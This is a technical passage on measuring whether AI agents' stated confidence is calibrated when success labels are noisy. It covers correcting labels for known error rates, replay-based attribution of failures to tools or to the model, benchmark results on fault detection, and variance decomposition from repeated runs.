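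Checking how much excluded trials could change a score matters more when many are excluded. For their analysis of why trials fail, Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of Terminal-Bench trials as infrastructure errors. If the other 73% had a success rate of 60%, the rate over all trials could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how many of the excluded trials would have passed. The true range is probably much narrower because many of these errors can occur before the agent does any work, but a score that omits the 27% doesn't show this uncertainty. They kept timeouts and graded the work the agent had left, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. A study that marks every timeout as a failure without grading it would record those passes as failures.

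### Correcting the labels

If $a$ and $b$ are known, one can undo the label errors on average. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, replace each recorded label with a corrected label

$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.85$, a recorded success becomes 1.1875 and a recorded failure becomes −0.0625. The averages of these values are right, although neither value makes sense for a single run. In the 90% group of the earlier example, 77% of the labels are successes, and 0.77 × 1.1875 − 0.23 × 0.0625 is exactly 0.90. The noise-corrected ECE replaces each group's success rate in the usual ECE with the average of its corrected labels. The mean confidence needs no correction, because label errors do not affect it. The average error rates within each group are therefore enough to make the correction, as Penso (2025) points out for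 medical images in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*.

The correction requires that $b$ differ from $a$ and that, among cases with the same true outcome, label errors be equally common at every confidence. It also makes the estimate noisier. Dividing by 0.8 widens the margin of error from label noise by a quarter, and with a poor labeller for whom $b - a$ is 0.2, the margin grows fivefold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that applying one shared pair of error rates to several models can bias the comparison between them, severely when the judge is weak. Someone comparing two agents should therefore estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each.

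The simplest way to estimate $a$ and $b$ is to have people carefully check a sample of runs. The number of checks needed can be calculated from Lee and colleagues' variance formula. In the 90% group, even with unlimited runs to score, the corrected rate is still uncertain by about eight points either way after checking 100 true successes and 100 true failures. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating $b$, because most runs in the group are true successes. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, followed by more checks of whichever kind of run contributes most to the uncertainty.

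#### Learning the error rates from disagreement

Hanada and Futami's main contribution applies when nobody knows the true outcomes. A single labeller's answers are not enough to determine $a$ and $b$, because 77% recorded successes could come from a 90% success rate with labelling errors or a 77% success rate without them. A majority vote reduces the errors but does not remove them. Three independent labellers with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.85$ would record 85% successes in the 90% group by majority vote, however many runs they labelled.

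Two labellers are enough if one also splits the runs into a low-confidence group and a high-confidence group. Suppose they give these answers:

| | Low-confidence runs | High-confidence runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 records a success | 25% | 65% |
| Labeller 2 records a success | 30% | 70% |
| Both record a success | 19.5% | 57.5% |

If the labellers' answers were unrelated, both would record a success in 25% × 30%, or 7.5%, of the low-confidence runs. They do so in 19.5%, an excess of 12 points, because both labellers' answers depend on the true outcome. For a group with true success rate $\mu$, the excess equals $(b_1 - a_1)(b_2 - a_2)\,\mu(1-\mu)$. The excess is also 12 points in the high-confidence group. Each labeller's recorded success rate is 40 points higher in the high-confidence group than in the low-confidence group, which equals that labeller's $b - a$ times the difference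 in true success rates.

The table has six numbers, and there are six unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and a true success rate for each group. If both labellers are better than chance, only one solution fits. The true success rates are 25% and 75%, with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.85$ for labeller 1, and $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.90$ for labeller 2. Without the better-than-chance condition, a solution with success and failure swapped would fit equally well.

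With three or more labellers, the pattern of agreement is enough without the groups. This could be important for agents because the two-labeller method fails if the groups have the same true success rate, and is unstable if the rates are close. Several of the agents described earlier had an AUROC near 0.5, so their high-confidence runs succeeded hardly more often than their low-confidence runs.

Estimating unknown error rates this way also requires the labellers' errors to be independent given the true outcome, which looks doubtful for failure attribution. Two labellers who read the same log will both miss the same silent fault, such as the stale museum page, and their agreement makes them seem more accurate than they are. In the extreme case, two labellers who always make the same mistakes never disagree, so the method estimates that both have an error rate of zero. Adding a labeller who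 checks the museum's own website would help more than adding a third who reads the log.

#### How large the remaining error is

Hanada and Futami prove a bound on the error of the corrected ECE that has three terms. Binning contributes an error because confidence and success rate vary within a group, and this shrinks as the groups get narrower. Sampling contributes one that grows with the number of groups, $M$, and shrinks with the number of runs, $n$. For a single labeller it is

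$$\frac{1}{b-a}\sqrt{\frac{2\,(M \ln 2 + \ln(2/\eta))}{n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $a$ and $b$ are the estimated values. The last term comes from errors in those estimates, again divided by $b - a$, so being wrong by 0.04 about $b$ can shift the ECE by up to 0.05 in the running example.

With ten groups, 1,000 runs and 95% probability, the bound's sampling term alone is 0.18, which is too large to be useful. But the bound covers the worst case, and the errors in simulation were much smaller. With 8,000 examples and three labellers whose error rates ranged from 6% to 18%, the average error was about 0.004 for two miscalibrated predictors, whose true ECEs were 0.08 and 0.09. It was 0.013 for a perfectly calibrated predictor, because ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance alone keeps it above zero. A plain majority vote did nearly as well in one of the miscalibrated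 cases. The correction is therefore most useful when labellers make many errors or are too few to outvote one another.

### Recalibrating to wrong labels

People often use the same labels to correct an agent's confidence, replacing each stated value with the success rate observed at that value. If the labels are wrong, the corrected confidence predicts the recorded outcome instead of the real one. To test how much harm this does, Hanada and Futami trained six kinds of predictor on four sets of tabular data, covering income, credit default, mortgages and medical spending, and simulated two to four labellers with known error rates. They also used real human labels for CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs, simplified to animal or vehicle. The table gives the ECE measured against the reference labels.

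| Recalibration | Tabular data, simulated labellers | Photographs, human labellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0803 | 0.0213 |
| Fitted to the average of the noisy labels | 0.1005 | 0.0435 |
| Fitted to the corrected labels | 0.0137 | 0.0047 |

Recalibrating to uncorrected labels was worse than doing nothing in both cases, and it doubled the error on the photographs. A researcher who had only the noisy labels would not have noticed, because when scored against their average, the harmful recalibration seemed to cut the ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 and the helpful one seemed to raise it to 0.043. The corrected ECE ranked the three options correctly without using the reference labels, even though earlier work on these photographs had found that errors depend on the picture, contrary to the method's assumptions.

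The correction did not always help. With temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence values through a single parameter, it worsened the ECE on the medical spending data from 0.107 to 0.121.

Hanada and Futami's paper concerns human annotators, and none of its experiments involves an agent. Its algebra also applies to failure attribution, since a wrongly charged failure is a wrong binary label, but its evidence about how well the assumptions hold does not carry over.

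*LWCal* (2026) confirms on nine tabular tasks that standard recalibration can be unreliable when labels are corrupted. It instead gives less weight to labels that contradict the predictor's own score. This would be risky for agents, because when an overconfident agent fails at 95% confidence, the failure contradicts the score, and the method would tend to discount the best evidence of overconfidence. The method includes a fallback for data with many apparent contradictions, but it is poorly suited to testing calibration because it relies on the score being tested.

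### Long tasks meet more faults

The correction assumes that label errors do not depend on confidence. For agents there is reason to doubt this, because longer runs are more likely to meet a fault. If each tool call fails independently with probability $f$, a run of $n$ calls meets at least one fault with probability $1 - (1-f)^n$. With a 1% fault rate, that is 4.9% for 5 calls and 45% for 60. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does the same calculation for errors in an agent's steps and finds that at 99% per-step reliability, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 69 steps.

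Typical runs make enough tool calls that even a low fault rate per call would affect many of them. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, the average run made between 24 and 45 tool calls, depending on the task. A 1% fault rate per call would affect 21% of runs with 24 calls and 36% of runs with 45. The runs averaged two to five tool-call errors each, some of which may have been the model's own malformed calls. Agents evidently recovered from many of these errors, and a fault spoils a run only if the agent cannot work around it.

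The assumption that faults are independent is also only a baseline. Järviniemi and colleagues saw errors come in bursts, which concentrate the same number of faults in fewer runs. Agents can also find it harder to recover after something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for an early coding agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

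Harder tasks tend to produce longer runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of three coding agents were between 13% and 83% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found longer failed runs for all 19 agents it examined, with gaps from 14% to 112%, but traced at least part of the gap to difficulty, because tasks that few agents solve produce longer runs whatever the outcome. Among agents attempting the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps. So on a given task, runs that would otherwise succeed may be slightly more exposed to faults. Defective graders also tend to occur on hard tasks. Of the 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 were hard and only two were easy.

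If an agent is less confident about hard tasks, as it should be, its low-confidence runs will contain more spoiled successes, so $b$ will vary with confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent attempts equal numbers of short tasks, which take 5 calls, and long tasks, which take 60. It gives 90% confidence on the short tasks and 50% on the long ones. Each call has a 1% chance of a fault, every fault spoils the run, and the record charges every failure to the model. A true success is then recorded as a success with probability 0.95 on short tasks and 0.55 on long ones, so $b$ averages 0.81 over all true successes.

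| | Short tasks | Long tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and true success rate | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Recorded success rate | 86% | 27% | 0.14 |
| Corrected with one $b$ for all runs | 106% | 34% | 0.16 |
| Corrected with a separate $b$ for each length | 90% | 50% | 0 |

Using a single correction for all the tasks is worse than using none. It overcorrects the short tasks, which makes a calibrated agent look underconfident on them, and undercorrects the long ones, which makes the agent look overconfident. Here the error is easy to spot because one corrected rate is 106%, but if the tasks differed less, no rate would exceed 100% to reveal it.

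The remedy is to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for short, medium and long tasks, and to correct each group with its own values. The grouping should use something fixed before the run, such as the usual number of calls in fault-free runs of the same task. The actual length of a run is a poor choice because faults can lengthen it through retries or cut it short through crashes. Each group also needs its own hand-checked runs or its own set of labellers, so most studies can probably manage no more than three or four groups.

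Discarding runs hit by environment faults can also distort a calibration score if the faults affect some kinds of task more than others. Suppose an agent gives 70% to 100 short and 100 long tasks, and would succeed in 90 of the short ones and 50 of the long ones, so it is calibrated overall. If faults hit 5 short runs and 45 long ones at random, and the researcher drops them all, 95 short and 55 long runs remain, with about 113 successes. The success rate is now 75%, and the agent looks underconfident because more of the hard tasks were dropped. Counting each remaining short run as 1/0.95 runs and each long one as 1/0.55 restores the original balance and the 70%. This is inverse-probability weighting, one of the standard remedies for missing outcomes that *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes. It works only if the chance of losing a run depends on things the researcher has recorded,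 such as length, and not on how the run would have ended.

Grouping by length does not help if the agent's confidence responds to the faults. An agent that reports its confidence after the run may notice an outage and lower its estimate from 90% to 10%. True successes spoiled by faults the agent noticed then collect at the bottom of the confidence scale, where $b$ can be close to zero, while $b$ stays near 1 at the top. The correction is therefore safer when the agent states its confidence before calling any tools.

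### Errors that cancel

A low ECE does not show that the labels were right, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin can cancel, as in the earlier example of ten runs. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warned in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that an apparent improvement in calibration may be only the result of this cancellation. In a minimal example from Hanada and Futami, a predictor assigns a probability of 25% half the time and 75% the other half, while the outcome is always a fair coin flip. Its true ECE is 0.25, but the measured ECE is zero when there is only one bin.

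Opposite label errors cancel in the same way. Suppose a calibrated agent predicts a 70% chance of success on each of 100 long runs and 100 short ones. On the long runs, environment faults spoil ten successes and someone records them as model failures, leaving 60 successes in 100 runs. On the short runs, someone wrongly blames the environment for 15 model failures and drops them, leaving 70 successes in 85 runs. The pooled success rate is 130 in 185, or 70.3%, so the ECE is 0.003. Calculating the ECE separately for each length and averaging the two, weighted by number of runs, gives 0.11.

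Splitting by length reveals this case only because each length had one kind of error. If both kinds occur in the same 100 runs, the record has 60 successes in 85, or 71%, and no grouping by length will show that a quarter of the runs are wrongly charged. The only way to find out is to check what went wrong in each run.

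## Finding out whether a tool or the model caused a failure

A log can show a tool fault and a failed run without showing that one led to the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label read off a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose changing the suspected cause, running the agent again and comparing the results. Checks that take less work can settle some cases before that. Reading the agent's reasoning works best at the end, because the log usually contains something that looks like a mistake, whether or not it caused the failure.

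### Five checks, in order

The first step is to check the grader and the machine by submitting a known-correct solution in the same environment. If the grader rejects it, or the machine runs out of memory, the failure is not evidence about the model. If the solution passes, a tool may still be at fault, because the solution may never call the tool that failed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that rates each suspected defect by its severity and the probability that it is real, and marks the doubtful ones for human review. Simulated users need checking too. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* that a simulated user who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is, and an overly literal one can make it look worse.

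The next step is to read the status codes and timings of the tool calls, which a script can do for every run. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores this execution status separately from the grader's score, so that a wrong answer, a crashed run and a missing score stay distinct. An error code proves that something broke, but not that it affected the result, since agents recover from many errors. A normal code proves even less, because the search that returned the old museum page would show a normal status and response time.

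The next step is to run the same task several times with the suspected fault and the same number of times without it. If the agent finds the right closing time in nine of ten runs with a current page and in one of ten with the old page, the fault clearly matters for this task. It may still not have caused the original failure, because a new run can diverge from the original as early as the first step. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) gives this as a reason to hold the earlier steps fixed instead of rerunning the whole task.

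An evaluator can find out whether a tool or the model caused a failure by replaying the model's recorded tool calls against a working version of the tool. If every output matches the recorded one, the tool was not at fault. If the outputs differ and the same actions now reach the goal, the tool caused the failure, as when a correct refund request failed only because the payment service was down. Replaying the calls is not enough for the museum run, because the search now returns the current page but the recorded answer is still "six", which the model wrote after reading the old page. The evaluator therefore has to stop the replay at the first output that differs and let the model continue from there.

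This continuation needs a control because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try regardless of what was changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. If reruns succeed by luck 10% of the time, five replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success 41% of the time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the rate of these chance successes. They restore the environment to the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent finish five times, then do the same with the original action. For a suspected tool fault, the equivalent control is to continue from the original faulty output.

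Replay also has to reproduce the earlier steps exactly, which is not always possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports exact replays for 80 of 111 coding runs. The others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another problem in a test environment whose tools failed at random. They restored 24 saved states that matched the originals exactly, but the saved data did not include the position of the random-number generator. With a 20% failure rate, 20 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the live run, and saving the generator's position removed the error. Comparing restored copies would not have exposed it, because five copies of each state agreed with one another every time.

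The model's reasoning is worth reading only after that. It can show what the model had seen when it acted and whether it noticed a problem, but it is a poor guide to where the run went wrong. In replay experiments, *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a trace identified the kind of failure far more reliably than it identified the failing step. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the cause is still unclear, with a note of the missing observation that would have settled it.

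### Changing the tool, the model or both

Sometimes a failed run contains both a tool fault and a model error. Correcting either one might have rescued the run, or both corrections might have been necessary. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single trace with two errors is consistent with either possibility. Running all four combinations of a faulty or healthy tool with the original or a stronger model distinguishes them. The table gives invented results for four failed runs, as the number of successes in ten reruns.

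| Failed run | Faulty tool, original model | Healthy tool, original model | Faulty tool, stronger model | Healthy tool, stronger model | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lookup; search finds nothing | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | Tool |
| Tax calculation; slow calculator | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Model |
| Museum hours; old page | 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | Shared: either change is enough |
| Refund; wrong order record and a complicated policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Shared: only both changes together work |

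In the museum row, the original model succeeds once it gets a current page. The stronger model usually succeeds even with the old page, because it identifies the page as old from its date and opens the museum's own website. The tool and the original model therefore both contributed to the failure. If all four numbers were close to zero, the evaluator should check the grader and the task.

Working-tool success depends only on the column with the healthy tool and the original model. By that measure the museum run counts as a success and the refund run as a failure, although a tool fault contributed to both. Reruns with the stronger model show whether a better agent would have coped with the fault. The result depends on which stronger model the evaluator picks, so the evaluator should pick it before the test. Ten reruns detect only large differences. The standard error of the gap between two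 cells can reach 22 percentage points, so a difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance.

Some methods reduce such results to a single division of blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for interacting steps, which average each cause's effect over the possible orders of fixing them. The same calculation can divide blame between a tool and a model. In the museum row, repairing the tool adds eight successes if it comes first and two if the stronger model is already in place, so the tool's share is five. Switching to the stronger model adds seven if it comes first and one if the tool is already repaired, so the model's share is four. In the refund row, each share is 4.5. It is better to report the four counts, because the shares are nearly even in both rows even though one repair is enough for the museum run and the refund run needs two.

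### False outputs that look right

The old museum page is also a case where we have to decide how much the model should have noticed. Diao and colleagues developed a rule for this to train agents by rewarding or penalising each decision separately. A language model judges each decision using only what the agent had seen by then, so later evidence cannot count against the agent. If an agent selects the wrong product and checks its stock before anything reveals the mistake, the stock check is not a new error. The agent does make a new error if it continues with the product after the mismatch appears, provided it had a permitted way to correct the mistake.

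A workable labelling rule is to treat a plausible but false tool output as the tool's failure, unless the model had already seen evidence against the output when it acted and had a permitted way to check it. The opposite rule treats every false output the model accepts as the model's failure.

Whether failures are attributed to the tool or the model can change whether an agent appears calibrated. Suppose an agent gives 80% confidence to each of 100 runs, and 62 succeed. In 18 of the 38 failures, the tool had returned an outdated page, and all 18 runs succeed when the model continues from a current page instead. With current pages, 80 of the 100 runs would succeed, which matches the agent's confidence. But in four of those 18 runs, the outdated page showed last spring's date and the model could have checked the museum's website with one more call, so those failures could also be attributed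 to the model.

| Rule | Failures counted as working-tool successes | Success rate | How the agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the model only if it ignored visible evidence | 14 | 76% | 4 points overconfident |
| Charge the model for every false output it accepted | 0 | 62% | 18 points overconfident |
| Charge the tool for every false output | 18 | 80% | Calibrated |

The bottom row is the literal reading of working-tool success, and the middle row is the same as system success here. The visible-evidence rule suits a developer better than either, because it counts a mistake against the model exactly when the model could have avoided it. The evaluator should choose a rule before seeing the scores and report how many runs would change label under the other rules.

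### What AgentChaosBench found

Replays are expensive, so many evaluators would like a language model to find the cause from the log alone. AgentChaosBench, a benchmark from August 2026, tests whether models can recognise environment faults this way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, built it from five applications in which three to five agents work together: a database assistant, a book writer, a social media manager, a web page generator and a recruitment assistant. They injected ten types of fault:

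- tools that failed or responded slowly
- messages between agents that timed out or arrived late
- calls that repeated in a loop, went to the wrong tool or went to the wrong agent
- oversized responses and corrupted tool outputs
- guardrails (checks meant to block forbidden requests) that let a request through

Each application ran five inputs without a fault and again under each fault, producing 25 fault-free traces and 250 faulty ones. Every agent used the same small model, with no random sampling. An automated audit compared each faulty trace with the fault-free run of the same input to look for the expected sign of the fault. The signs were clear for every fault except delayed messages between agents, which normal variation in the agents' work often masked.

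Four locally run models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ranked the correct fault type first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro reached 24.8%. No detector identified the responsible component in more than 31% of cases, or both the type and the component in more than 22%.

Explicit errors were easy to identify, and every detector listed a failed tool among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. Slow tools were harder to identify, even though the delay was visible. A slow tool added about 15 seconds to a call, but the best detector listed this fault in only 11 of 25 cases.

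Zhang and colleagues then gave three of the small models the matching fault-free run for comparison. The table shows how often the largest of the three, Qwen3-14B, listed a fault among its top three guesses without the fault-free run, and what changed when it had that run.

| Fault | Listed from one trace, out of 25 | Effect of a fault-free reference |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized response | 1 | Up 55 points |
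| Slow tool | 9 | Up 35 points |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 5 | Better for some detectors |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 3 | Better for some detectors |
| Corrupted output | 5 | Down 5 to 15 points across detectors |
| Bypassed guardrail | 1 | Unchanged or down by up to 5 points |

A reference helps when the fault changes something measurable, such as a response's size, duration or destination. It does not help when recognising the fault requires knowing what is true or what the policy forbids, as with the old museum page. A forged approval looks the same as a genuine one, even side by side. A corrupted output differs from the reference, but nothing in the text shows that the difference is an error.

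Naming one of ten faults is harder than deciding whether the environment caused the failure, so these percentages understate how well a detector might do on the simpler question. A detector that mistakes a slow tool for a slow message is still right to attribute the problem to the environment. However, the detectors usually classified a bypassed guardrail as no fault, and the smallest model recognised only 1 of the 25 fault-free runs. DeepSeek-v4-pro also changed its first choice in 48% of cases when the researchers ran it again. Even correctly finding a fault doesn't show that the fault caused the failure. These labels are too unreliable to use in a calibration score without correction, particularly where silent faults are common, because most of those faults would be wrongly attributed to the model.

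### How well people and models agree

People agree closely when they label something they can see in the log. For *Harness-Bench* (2026), two people marked errors such as invalid tool calls, where the tool's response is visible. They gave the same complete set of labels to 97 of 100 runs, and a language model matched them about as often.

Annotators agree less when the label concerns a cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), expert agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step where the failure began, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Published agreement rates can also leave out the hardest attributions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, using the similar Cohen's kappa. But its annotators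 judged only the agent's thoughts and actions, not the environment's responses, so they never had to choose between tool and model. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators first excluded infrastructure failures, then discussed the cases that could have been either a reasoning error or an uninformative tool output until they agreed.

Studies that do include tool problems among their labels give mixed results. Zhou and colleagues had two people and a model apply 17 error codes to 42 runs. The people agreed with each other 86.8% of the time and with the model 88.0%. High agreement is easier to reach here because any given code is probably absent from most runs, and two labellers who both leave it out count as agreeing. *AgentRx* (2026) has separate categories for system failures and for misread tool outputs. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the paper's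 baseline judge chose the right category for 31% of failures and the right step for 30%. Showing the judge which constraints the run had violated raised these figures to 44% and 43%.

*ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe runs, found a much wider gap between people and models. Three graduate students matched the benchmark's failure-mode labels 67% of the time on average, compared with 16.5% for the best model. Stronger judges also often disagree with one another. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models from different companies each picked the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs and only two agreed on 346, which left 384 for people to decide.

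High accuracy at naming the step that caused a failure can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. When they replayed 596 τ-bench failures, only 66 had a step after which success was impossible. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early.

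#### When a person should decide

Jarmak would let programs sort failures and propose causes, but would require a named person to decide any case that changes a reported result, removes a test item or assigns responsibility. One reason is that automated methods are often wrong. Jarmak cites work by Shaokun Zhang and others on logs from 127 multi-agent systems, where the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. A later method reached 36.2% for identifying the step. A person can also record the evidence and the alternatives considered, so that someone else can challenge the verdict.

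But people disagree too, and a person who reads only the log will miss the same silent faults as a program. Programs are also useful for suggesting what to test. Canale and Soulis asked 13 leading models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated back office by changing one action. The best success rate was 51 points above the control, though there were five runs that no model could repair. A sensible approach is to use programs to propose causes, replays to test them, and people to decide the cases that remain in doubt.

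People need to review the doubtful failures only if the verdicts could change the conclusion. To check this, the evaluator can calculate the calibration score twice, first attributing all the doubtful failures to the model and then attributing them all to the environment. If the conclusion is the same both times, no review is needed. In the stale-page example, the success rate would be 62% if the model were at fault and 80% if the environment were. The agent is therefore either badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated, so someone should examine all 18 runs.

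### Measuring attribution errors with known faults

With thousands of failures, an evaluator may have to rely on automated labels and correct for their errors. The correction requires $s$, the share of tool-caused failures that the labeller labels as tool-caused, and $e$, the share of model-caused failures that it wrongly labels as tool-caused.

To estimate $s$, choose tasks that the agent almost always completes with healthy tools, inject a fault and keep the runs that now fail. To estimate $e$, collect failures from runs in which the tools are known to have worked. The labeller must not know which runs are which. If a share $\pi$ of the failures in the real evaluation was due to tools, the labeller will blame tools for a share

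$$r = s\pi + e(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{r-e}{s-e}$$

Suppose the labeller blames the tool in 20 of 40 failures with injected tool faults and in 4 of 40 failures with working tools, so $s = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$. In the real evaluation, the agent reports 80% confidence on 400 runs. It succeeds in 260, and the labeller blames tools for 38 of the 140 failures, or 27%. The formula gives $\pi = 0.43$, or about 60 failures caused by tools.

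| Treatment of the 140 failures | Working-tool successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All charged to the model | 260 of 400 | 65% |
| Labels taken at face value | 298 of 400 | 74.5% |
| Labels corrected | 320 of 400 | 80% |

The same figures give the two probabilities needed to correct a calibration score. The probability that a true failure is recorded as a success is $a = e = 0.10$. The probability that a true success is recorded as a success is $b$. Of the 320 true successes, the 260 that tools didn't spoil and half of the 60 that they did are recorded as successes, so $b$ is 290/320, or 0.91. With 40 test runs of each kind, errors in $s$ and $e$ alone leave the corrected success rate uncertain by about seven points either way, compared with about three points with 200 of each.

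It is easy to measure $s$ and neglect $e$. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested language-model judges on 300 customer-service runs with one injected agent error each and on 100 clean runs. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 84% of the errors that spoiled the outcome, but it also flagged many of the clean runs from which those faulty runs had been made, so the difference was only 39 points. It flagged 45% of the errors that left the outcome intact, 5 points more than for the matching clean runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged 86% of all errors and none of the clean runs. Mohammadi injected only agent errors, but pairing each faulty run with a clean twin also works for tool faults.

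Researchers can also leave out poor labels instead of correcting them. Diao and colleagues accept a category of judgment only if people have checked at least 50 examples and the upper confidence limit on its error rate is no more than 10%. Because they test six categories at once, the limit is strict enough that a single error in 50 examples disqualifies a category. This works for training because an agent can learn from the remaining labels. In a calibration study, dropping hard-to-label failures would bias the sample, so they should stay in, marked as unresolved.

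Both approaches depend on the mix of faults. In AgentChaosBench, Qwen3-14B listed the right fault in all 25 cases of a failed tool but in only 5 of 25 cases of corrupted output. On an equal mix of the two, its $s$ would be 60%. If nine in ten real faults were corrupted outputs, $s$ would be 28%, and a correction based on 60% would still attribute many of the failures caused by tools to the model. The mix of injected faults should therefore match the mix in the real evaluation, which the evaluator can estimate by replaying a random sample of the failures.

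## Repeating runs in frozen and changing environments

Repeated runs can show how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the environment, how much from the model's random draws, and how much from differences between tasks that the agent's confidence did not reflect. A calibration study may need only these totals, and they can be estimated without finding the cause of every failure, which is a lot of work.

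### Why one run per task is not enough

Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks, attempts each task once, and succeeds on 600. Its chance of success may really be 60% on every task, so the failures are due to chance. Or it might always succeed on 600 of the tasks and always fail on the other 400, and its estimates are all 60% only because it doesn't know which are which. Both cases can produce the same results, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

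A second run of every task can distinguish the two cases. In the first case, both runs succeed on about 360 tasks and they disagree on about 480. In the second, both succeed on 600 and they never disagree. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using X-rays that may show a bone in need of a cast. If only one doctor labels each scan, the labels for a set of ambiguous scans look the same as those for an even mix of clear positives and clear negatives. Two independent doctors would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

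### Frozen pairs and redrawn pairs

Two runs of an agent can also disagree because the environment changed between them, so the design needs two kinds of pair. In a frozen pair, both runs use the same environment state. In a redrawn pair, each run uses a state drawn separately from the range of conditions the study is meant to describe. The state is everything that determines how the environment responds to any call the agent might make, such as the contents of the search index, the files on the machine and which services are down.

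The evaluator asks the agent for its confidence on each task before any tool call and groups the tasks by that confidence. Confidence reported after the run could put two runs of the same task in different groups. If the agent's answer varies, the evaluator can ask several times and use the average. Each task then needs at least two runs in one frozen state and at least two with the state redrawn. Four runs can meet both requirements. Two runs in state A and two in state B make two frozen pairs, and matching each A run with each B run makes four redrawn pairs. The evaluator should record system success as the outcome, since faults are part of the state.

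Redrawn states must be independent. Faults often come in bursts, so two runs a minute apart may hit the same outage and behave like a pair run in a frozen environment. It is safer to run them on different days, or with different copies of the index and different simulated users.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success on a given task in a given state, $m$ the average of $p$ over the states that the task could meet, and $\mu$ the average of $m$ over the tasks in the group. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

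$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(m)}_{\text{ignorance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid \text{task})\bigr]}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Nobody can observe $p$ or $m$ directly, because a run shows only success or failure. But the two runs of a frozen pair succeed independently with the same chance $p$, so both succeed with probability $p^2$. In a redrawn pair, both succeed with probability $m^2$. If $F$ is the share of frozen pairs in which both runs succeed and $R$ is the same share for redrawn pairs, then

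$$\text{ignorance} = R - \mu^2, \qquad \text{environment} = F - R, \qquad \text{remainder} = \mu - F$$

Suppose the group consists of tasks at 60% confidence, and that good and bad states are equally likely.

| | Good state | Bad state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| The other half | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The average success rate is 60%, so the agent is calibrated. Both runs succeed in (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.09)/4, or 41%, of frozen pairs and in (0.49 + 0.25)/2, or 37%, of redrawn pairs. Two runs of unrelated tasks would both succeed 36% of the time. Ignorance therefore accounts for 0.37 − 0.36 = 0.01 of the variance, and the environment for 0.41 − 0.37 = 0.04. That leaves 0.19 of the total variance of 0.24.

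The parts also show how much the Brier score could improve. An agent that gives 60% every time scores 0.24. If it could tell the two kinds of task apart, it would give 70% or 50% and score 0.23. If it also knew the state, it would score 0.19. The remaining 0.19 comes mostly from sampling randomness, and from any environment changes that the freeze failed to stop.

Ignorance here refers to the agent's confidence, not its skill. A task that the agent can never do adds nothing to the variance by itself. It adds to ignorance only if the agent gives it the same confidence as tasks it can do.

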